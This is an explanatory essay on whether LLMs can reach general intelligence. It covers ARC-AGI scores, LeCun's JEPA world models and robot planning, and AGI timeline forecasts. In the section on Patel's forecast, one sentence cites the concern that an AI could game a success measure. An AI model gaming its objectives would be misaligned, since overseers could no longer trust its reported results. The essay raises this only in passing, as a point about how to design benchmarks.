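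Version 2 of the ARC-AGI test, released in March 2025, has puzzles with several interacting rules. People take about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a version 1 puzzle. In December 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, while a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures that Longterm Wiki reproduces. By July 2026, several models had passed 90% without a system built around them.

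Targeted training probably explains part of this rise. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes a puzzle in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. The models couldn't have memorised the private answers, but enough practice makes new puzzles less unfamiliar. Specialised training can help a lot on this test. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a network with only 7 million parameters, far too small to be a useful LLM, that scored 45% on version 1.

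### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work out how to win by trying things and seeing what happens, which is close to what Sutton means by learning from experience. The games for official scoring are private and deliberately unlike the public ones.

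If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, with a limit on the extra credit for using fewer actions than the person. An AI that takes ten times as many actions scores 1%, so blind trial and error scores close to zero.

The best model scored 0.5% at launch. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores from later in the year:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
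|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of the jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 comes from a change in the surrounding software. ARC Prize's standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping that reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. When ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

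GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The like-for-like improvement over GPT-5.6 is from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in two months. With OpenAI's settings, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so remembering what had happened mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

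That memory is general-purpose software that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT, so it doesn't contain anyone's strategy for the games. By contrast, a system with hand-built strategies, which researchers at Duke University designed for a few public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Training on many similar games could still have helped Astra, and outsiders can't inspect its training data to check.

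With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the test had the 55 games of the original private set. The human testers cost about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

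These results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement that LLMs "will not be surprised by what happens next". By playing one game, Astra worked out the positions of objects, what each control did and which actions to take next, and recorded all of this in its notes. But each game takes people only minutes, always follows the same rules and has a definite end. A job has none of these features, and playing the games did not change Astra's weights.

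### New paradigm or addition

Sutton's deepest objection is that gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, finds a solution to the problems a network is trained on but does nothing to favour one that will transfer to other problems. He regards catastrophic forgetting as proof. If he is right, an LLM that kept updating its weights would have this problem, but so would most other neural networks. Sutton himself said that no current method is good at transfer. His objection is therefore a reason to look for better learning algorithms, but it doesn't count against starting with an LLM.

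Greenblatt thinks the difference between models and people is one of degree. People mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thinks models are worse at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each attempt, but are improving at both. The evidence that they are getting better at learning from each attempt is now strong within a session, where Astra needed less experience than people did. It is much weaker for changes to the weights, since a pass-or-fail reward carries so little information.

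One way to connect the two is to let a system learn quickly in its context and then train its weights on what it worked out. Lenton and colleagues expect the software around models to develop in this direction. Parts of this approach already exist. The winners of the 2024 ARC contest adjusted their network's weights on the examples in each puzzle, and TTT-Discover trained a model on its own attempts at a single problem. Neither reused most of what its model had learned, so neither had to solve the hard problem of keeping useful lessons for months without losing older ones.

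The games also allowed a rough comparison of systems that start from an LLM with systems that start from nothing. The winner of a trial contest in the summer of 2025 was a small network that used reinforcement learning to find out which actions changed the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, more than any leading LLM scored on the full test when it launched the next March. This seemed to support Sutton, although the games were different. Within six months of the launch, an LLM-based system had a nearly perfect score.

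An LLM that keeps learning after its release would still be an LLM, so building one would not support claim C, that human-level ability needs a different architecture. Sutton could be right that continual learning is essential but wrong about the kind of system it has to start from. In December 2025, Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning had, with an early version in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years later. He has since changed his forecast and expects human-level AI much sooner.

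## The physical world and the case for world models

The ARC games take place on a small grid where each control does the same thing every time. LeCun's objection to LLMs is about the physical world, which is much messier. In *World Models* (2026), the slides for his April lecture at Brown, he asked why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear the dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours as teenagers do. His answer is that language is simple compared with the physical world, so a machine that learned mainly from text hasn't learned the harder part. Of the arguments for claim C (that LLMs cannot reach human-level general ability without a different architecture), this one comes with the most detailed design for a replacement.

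### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun starts from the observation, set out in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, that people and animals learn an enormous amount of background knowledge about the world. Much of it never gets written down, because readers already know what happens to a cup pushed off a table. He then compares the data that a child and an LLM receive:

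| | LLM | Child of four |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 30 trillion tokens | 16,000 waking hours |
| Size | 3 bytes per token | 2 million optic nerve fibres, 1 byte per second each |
| Total | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |

Reading that much text at nine hours a day would take a person about 400,000 years. The child has taken in slightly more data in four years.

But bytes measure the size of a signal, not how much there is to learn from it. What the eyes send to the brain changes little from one moment to the next, and both eyes see nearly the same scene. If only 1% of it is new, about 10¹² bytes remain. Text is repetitive too, but less so. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 amounts to about 2.8 bits per token, compared with 24 bits (three bytes) uncompressed, so the text shrinks about eightfold, to 10¹³ bytes, which puts the LLM ahead by a factor of nine. The 1% is made up, but the child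 originally led by only about a quarter, so any estimate that shrinks vision much more than text reverses the result.

Redundant data can still be useful, since a learner can only predict things that follow a pattern. The comparison also leaves out touch, the child's own experiments, and what evolution built into the brain. People who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence although they receive almost none of that visual data. V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun helped to build, trained on over a million hours of video, about 60 times the child's waking hours, and is still nothing like a four-year-old, so the quantity of data can't be the main difference. LeCun's comparison does show that video is a huge source of information that a text-only model never uses.

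### Predicting a summary instead of the pixels

He next argues that the method behind LLMs doesn't work on continuous, noisy data such as video. An LLM can give a probability to every token on a fixed list, but no program can list every possible next frame of a video, since even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. A program can predict a single frame instead. But if a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error shows a half-transparent ball on each side, which is why early video predictions were blurry.

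Newer generators avoid the blur by picking one possible outcome at random. LeCun still objects that they have to fill in every detail, including details that nobody could predict or would need. He prefers a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part. The summary can include the path of a moving car and leave out the position of each leaf behind it.

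Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained their model like this:

1. The training program hides parts of a video y, leaving the visible part x.
2. An encoder E turns x into lists of numbers, called a representation.
3. A second encoder Ē does the same for the whole video.
4. A predictor P guesses the representation of the hidden parts, given their positions Δ.
5. The program adjusts E and P to reduce the error ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences over the hidden parts.

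If both encoders gave the same numbers for every video, the prediction would always be perfect, but the numbers would contain no information about the videos. To prevent this collapse, the program sets Ē's weights to a slow-moving average of E's and never adjusts them to reduce the error. LeCun's more recent LeJEPA method instead pushes the representations of different inputs to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, which keeps them from all being equal.

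### Planning by imagining the result

LeCun also thinks a system needs to predict the effects of its actions. He describes LLM-based agents as going straight from a situation to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". This description is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's play in the ARC games, where it worked out what the controls did and planned its moves. The description better fits robot controllers that only imitate recorded movements.

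To make V-JEPA 2 useful for planning, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the current representation and a movement, it predicts the next representation. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for the actions a that minimise

‖P(a, z_now) − z_goal‖₁,

where z_now and z_goal are the representations of the current view and the goal. It imagines 800 random actions, keeps the ones that end nearest the goal, samples new actions around those, and repeats this ten times. The robot then makes one movement, and the planner starts again from what the camera sees.

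The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. Octo is an older controller that imitates demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
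| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every detail wastes effort, although it was a first attempt at controlling a robot with Cosmos.

However, V-JEPA 2 needed a lot of help from people. For pick-and-place tasks, they gave it pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked.

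### Longer plans and larger models

Without the intermediate pictures, the same planner never completed a pick-and-place task. To move a cup, the arm first has to reach it, which can make the scene look less like the goal. Prediction errors also build up over a long plan, much as LeCun says they do in LLMs.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reduced both problems by adding a second world model that predicts in larger jumps. The planner first searches for a few jumps that reach the goal, then for the small steps that complete the first jump. If there were ten options at each of 12 steps, a planner without jumps would face 10¹² possible plans. With three jumps of four steps each and ten options per jump, it would compare 1,000 rough plans and then 10,000 detailed ways to make the first jump. Given a single picture of the goal, the robot now placed a cup correctly 70% of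 the time and a box 60% of the time.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained the largest JEPA predictor so far, with 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot. In simulation, new abilities appeared one after another as training compute grew. Moving the arm took about 10²⁰ operations, getting round an obstacle 10²¹ to 10²², and pushing an object towards a target about 10²². The largest training run used about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute, not counting the video encoder, so nobody knows what a JEPA could do with as much compute as a leading LLM. But the team's scaling law suggests that the model has already learned most of what it can from its 6,692 hours of robot data.

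Results from November vary with the difficulty of the tasks. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) used six tasks that each tested one property, such as opening a drawer with a cup in the way. V-JEPA 2's planner succeeded in 24 of 120 trials. A planner that also learned from practice which subgoals it could reach succeeded in 64. On five simpler tasks, a planner in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) completed 85 of 100 trials when given a goal picture and 94 when given a typed instruction. It had been trained on 200 recordings from the same arm.

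### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to develop this approach at his own company, AMI Labs. IBM reports that it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. The company planned to spend its first year entirely on fundamental research, with industrial products years away, according to *The Billion-Dollar Bet on 'World Models'*. LeCun hopes to model machines such as jet engines, which have over a thousand sensors each. Text is of limited use for modeling such machines, so the company could succeed even if he is wrong about LLMs.

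AMI Labs' results up to December 2026 are mostly research methods. French Tech Journal, which tracks news about the company, lists LeWorldModel, a world model that learns directly from pixels, and LeVJEPA, a simpler way to learn from video. It also credits the company with *H-JEPA* (2026), which trains several levels of world model together. H-JEPA made better plans on recorded robot videos, but its developers had not yet tested it in live control of a physical robot. The list also includes a robot planner with a 70% success rate at pick-and-place. This appears to be the hierarchical planner described above, whose paper lists affiliations with Meta, New York University, Mila and Brown.

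### Robots that start from a language model

Most leading LLMs now take images as well as text. An encoder cuts an image into patches and turns each one into numbers that the model processes alongside the words. The model doesn't have to predict any pixels, so the blurring problem doesn't stop it from using images.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from such a network and learns from robot recordings to produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, including 4 billion from Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model. Most of the rest belong to a smaller network that starts with random numbers and refines them into a short, smooth movement. LeCun can fairly point out that this smaller network doesn't work one token at a time.

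π0.7 follows instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. It folded a T-shirt with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, an unfamiliar task, while a person coached it step by step.

The system can also use a world model, a separate image generator that draws the scene as it should look a few moments later. The controller then tries to produce that scene. This is a generative model, the kind LeCun tells researchers to abandon. Robotera, a Chinese company, has built a controller that predicts how the scene will change before choosing its movements. The company reports a success rate of 58.5% on real robot arms without extra training, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026).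 Generating images may be wasteful, but LeCun's claim that it "does not work" for such data is too strong.

Unfamiliar tasks are still difficult. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) found that π0.5, an earlier model in the same series, averaged 24% on tasks it had not trained on, though it completed some familiar ones nearly every time. A newer controller in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) scored 92.5% on short, familiar tasks and 82.5% on a longer task under unfamiliar conditions. The second figure includes partial credit for completed steps, so it overstates how often the robot finished the task.

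Homes are a harder test. The robot maker Figure had its humanoids tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never been in. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. The gain came from data, so it doesn't help much in choosing between architectures.

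General-purpose LLMs have also become good at controlling robots. In November 2026, LLMs held the top two places on a robot-control index, ahead of every specialised controller, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with speeding up progress. On five benchmarks, the best system can now do 43% of the tasks reliably, meaning in at least four out of five attempts. The figure was 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. The robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Even so, one would not expect these results if LLMs were "completely helpless" in the physical world, as LeCun put it at Brown University.

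### The two approaches on the same tasks

Two of the JEPA papers also tested π0-FAST and π0.5, both VLAs from 2025, on the same tasks as their own planners. The first two rows come from the hierarchical planner and the others from RoboJEPA's largest model.

| Task | JEPA planner | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup | 70% | 52% | 68% |
| Pick up and place a box | 60% | 18% | 36% |
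| Grasp | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick up and place | 27% | 40% | 53% |

The JEPA planners won four of the five comparisons, though their lead with the cup was only one trial in 50. The hierarchical planner trained on about 1/77 as much data as the VLAs, which is the best evidence in these tests for LeCun's approach.

The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the planners got a picture of the finished scene, which shows exactly where the cup should go, while the VLAs got a written instruction. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting partly because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data, and they warn against comparing the figures directly. Neither paper tested π0.7 or the general-purpose LLMs that now lead Playground's index. The results therefore show that JEPA planners can compete with VLAs from 2025 on simple tasks with one arm,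 but not that they are ahead now.

### Not sufficient, or not needed?

LeCun's recent statements about LLMs are milder than his reputation for predicting that they will be obsolete within a few years. In July he called LLMs useful but denied that they lead to real intelligence, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. At Brown he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. If his own approach needs that long just to look promising, it is unlikely to replace LLMs soon. LLMs show no sign of becoming obsolete in robotics either, where they should be weakest according to his argument.

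French Tech Journal also notes that LeCun and Marcus have both said they meant a "pure LLM". If that means a network trained only on text, they are right that it can't run a robot, which needs cameras, a way to produce movements and experience of moving. But adding those things to an LLM doesn't make it a different architecture in the sense of claim C, as long as the LLM remains the main learned part, as it does in π0.7's controller. Claim C is still open for robots, because none of these systems can do housework reliably. It would gain support if JEPA planners outperformed the latest LLM-based controllers over a wide range of tasks.

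Claim D, that the eventual system will contain nothing of importance from LLMs, has much less support. Assran and colleagues themselves connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, and the combined system got the best results for its size on several tests. They also suggest linking world models to language models so that people can state goals in words.

LeCun's own example of planning also suggests a role for LLMs. In his slides, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The upper levels of the plan involve choosing an airport and an airline and finding a taxi, and only the lower levels involve moving through the building and down to the street. An LLM already contains a great deal of information about airports and taxis, so it could supply the upper levels while a JEPA handled the movements.

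## What the evidence does to forecasts

LeCun thinks LLMs won't lead to human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects human-level AI within two or three years. Someone could accept both views by expecting researchers to find a better architecture soon. To turn a view about LLMs into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the present approach is to be enough, and how long the delay will be if it isn't.

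### From a dead end to a date

Let s be the probability that LLMs, with tools and other additions but no different architecture, are enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across the board. The chance of AGI by a given year is then

P = s × F + (1 − s) × G,

where F is the chance of AGI by that year if the present approach is enough, and G is the chance if it isn't. F is below 100% because even a sufficient approach takes time. G is above zero because somebody may find what is missing.

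With made-up numbers for 2032 and F at 70%, the formula gives:

| | Long delay (G = 15%) | Short delay (G = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast (s = 80%) | 59% | 64% |
| Sceptic (s = 20%) | 26% | 46% |

Shortening the delay adds only 5 points to the enthusiast's forecast but 20 to the sceptic's. A sceptic's date therefore depends mostly on how fast people find new ideas, and a low opinion of LLMs is little help in estimating that.

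In a 2025 dialogue with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have only a few. Demski disagreed and gave about a 50% chance of a rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029. He pointed out that laboratories had changed their approach twice when it reached its limits, with chat training in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. A laboratory whose idea fails can also try another. These points support expecting a short delay if the present approach fails as much as they support the approach itself.

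### How far a surprising proof should move people

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false).

Suppose that early in 2026 one person is 80% sure of claim B, in the form that the present recipe will stop improving that year. Another is 80% sure of claim C, that the recipe can't reach human-level ability without a different architecture. In November, a mathematician and an LLM prove the Riemann hypothesis. All the numbers here are illustrative:

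| | Claim B | Claim C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the proof if the claim is true | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of the proof if it is false | 5% | 5% |
| Odds before | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Odds after | 0.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Belief after | 29% | 67% |

The proof surprises both people, but only the one who holds B has to give up their view. If models had stopped improving early in the year, they would probably have been too weak to help much with the proof, so it counts heavily against B. Under C, a system can be superb at proofs and still be unable to learn a job. Sutton had already set mathematics apart from learning about the world, so the proof is nearly as likely if he is right as if he is wrong, and it should hardly change his view.

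The second person's s rises from 20% to 33%, which raises their forecast for 2032 from 26% to 33%. They should also reconsider the delay, because a model that can prove hard theorems might help find a better architecture. If they double G to 30%, the forecast rises to 43%, and more than half of the total increase comes from revising the delay.

Repeating the calculation for every new theorem would be wrong. Ten results that each halved the odds would take C from 80% to 0.4%, but once a model has proved one famous theorem, others are much less surprising whether or not C is true. The person who believed B can also keep moving the date, say from 2026 to 2028, but each new date is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

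### What sceptics predicted

In early 2025, sceptics could point out that LLMs had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel had asked guests on his podcast why, given that the models had memorised nearly all human knowledge. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice, for example, that two known facts about symptoms pointed to a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) noted in February that he had received no good answers, and he raised the question again in April in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Questions about the Future of AI*. LLMs have since made many such connections in mathematics, but it is much less clear whether they have done so in medicine, the field of Patel's example.

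In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, published *A Bear Case*, one of the most detailed sceptical forecasts. He gave his overall picture a probability of about 80%. The table compares his main predictions with what had happened by December 2026. The scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

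| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 would bring small improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps" | Wrong, at least in mathematics |
| Longer reasoning probably wouldn't lead to "math being solved" | Looks wrong for well-defined problems, but open for new theories |
| Reports of innovations by AI would prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Models would probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Too early: 40% by then, 94% by September 2026 |
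| Reinforcement learning wouldn't help much where answers are hard to check | Mixed: large gains in forecasting, none visible in research judgement |
| AI would replace surprisingly few workers | Right so far |
| The present approach won't produce AGI | Undecided |

Ruthenis also wrote that if mathematics were solved, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". He gave the remaining 20% to a scenario in which people used LLMs' skill at short mathematics and coding problems to build something that could improve itself. Even in his main scenario, he expected someone to find the missing ideas in roughly five to 15 years, so he was forecasting a delay rather than a permanent barrier.

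Cole Wyeth, whose description of LLM abilities Ruthenis had adapted, changed his mind sooner. After AlphaEvolve appeared in May 2025, he wrote that he had not expected so much progress so soon, and that he was now much less sure about the limits of LLMs and less ready to dismiss very short timelines. He also noted that the problems it solved seemed suited to exhaustive search. He updated by a sensible amount, since AlphaEvolve's records were better evidence of what LLMs could do with an evaluator than of general intelligence.

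Other sceptics were more confident. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts. Tao told Patel that teams of people and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". The Riemann proof fits Tao's prediction, unlike the hundreds of results that OpenAI got mostly from single prompts.

In a survey of researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Ilya Sutskever similarly expected that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI could do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Neither prediction has been proved wrong, because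 the laboratories have changed their methods as well as the scale, and the advances of 2026 therefore don't show what scale alone would have achieved.

### What experts and optimists predicted

Most other forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

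A year later, expectations had risen but were still too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance were the same each year, that would be about 6% a year, and it happened within the first year. Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s as recently as July, and to about 2035 just before Alpöge announced the proof. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than those dates. When someone asked Claude about such an attempt, it gave a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days.

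Within a week of the proof, the odds on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

Optimists have missed too. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were:

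- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

A record of one in five looks poor, but the site selects the loudest claims and counts late successes as misses. Todd looked at a wider range of forecasts and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he had some reason to favour the fast forecasts, but his own numbers for mathematics were also far too low. He had given only a 7% chance of a Millennium-type result by the end of 2027.

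Forecasts about the economy did better. Most of the people Todd compared expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there has been none. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

### Patel's change of mind

According to the Limitless Podcast, Patel once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Early in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026) gave a much shorter forecast on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

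Patel's main argument is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics LLMs already do well. Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research, because laboratories want methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake. One of his examples is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier by combining ideas they already had.

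Critics asked who would choose the measure of success. Cindy Wu argued that turning a vague goal into a score that a system can't game is most of the work of making AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests measures such as the loss on unseen text and how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the data improvements came from better filtering and synthetic text, neither of which requires expertise in another field.

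This answers only part of Wu's objection. A lower loss doesn't always bring the abilities people want, and models can now master new games but still can't do most jobs. Patel agrees about the jobs. He still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything, and complains that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he has changed his estimate of how long such weaknesses will last, because he expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. That forecast is consistent with a low s in the formula, as long as G is high.

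### Forecasts at the end of 2026

People who give a date for AGI often mean different things by it. In an October interview with the Wall Street Journal's magazine, Hassabis shortened his forecast to two or three years. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Digg (November 2026) reported Legg's latest estimate.

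The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has changed its forecast several times. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected AI to replace human AI researchers altogether in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large a probability of less than 4%. METR gave a wide range for its estimate, so much of this change depends on one uncertain figure.

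| Forecaster | Date (2026) | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 25 November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October | Human-level thinking across a broad range | Within two to three years |
| Patel | 13 November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
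| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel | April–May | The same | Median 2050 |

The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which defines AGI as an AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that has such tasks. It must cost at most five times as much to run as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The median dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist thinks is 80% likely. An expert who gave all the median answers would therefore put only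 a 40% chance on AGI by 2050, and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The survey took place before the autumn's proofs, and progress was already outpacing its short-term forecasts. Panellists expected the longest software task that AI could finish 80% of the time to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

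### Which disagreements are about LLMs

Erdil's date is late even though he doesn't think LLMs are weak. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a very large speed-up of this kind within three years, and Kokotajlo gives over 50%.

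A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to

L^a × K^(1−a),

where L is the amount of research labour, K is the computing power for experiments, and a is the importance of labour. If AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the computing power stays the same, research goes ten times as fast when a is 0.5 but only 1.6 times as fast when a is 0.1. Two people could agree about everything LLMs can do and still differ this much, because nobody knows the right value of a.

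Erdil also expects the rest of the economy to take time to adapt. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, one of them compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as extra horsepower. This is a reason to expect full automation long after the first AI that could do most jobs, whatever its architecture.

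Sutton, LeCun and Ruthenis disagree with the optimists about LLMs, but less than it seems. Hassabis has one of the shortest forecasts, yet 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. If that takes a new architecture, Hassabis could be right about the date and LeCun could be right about claim C.

Much then depends on whether LLMs can help invent what they lack. In the most direct test so far, two leading models fell well short of a human invention in post-training. That result doesn't support the forecasts with the shortest timelines, but the test covered only one invention.
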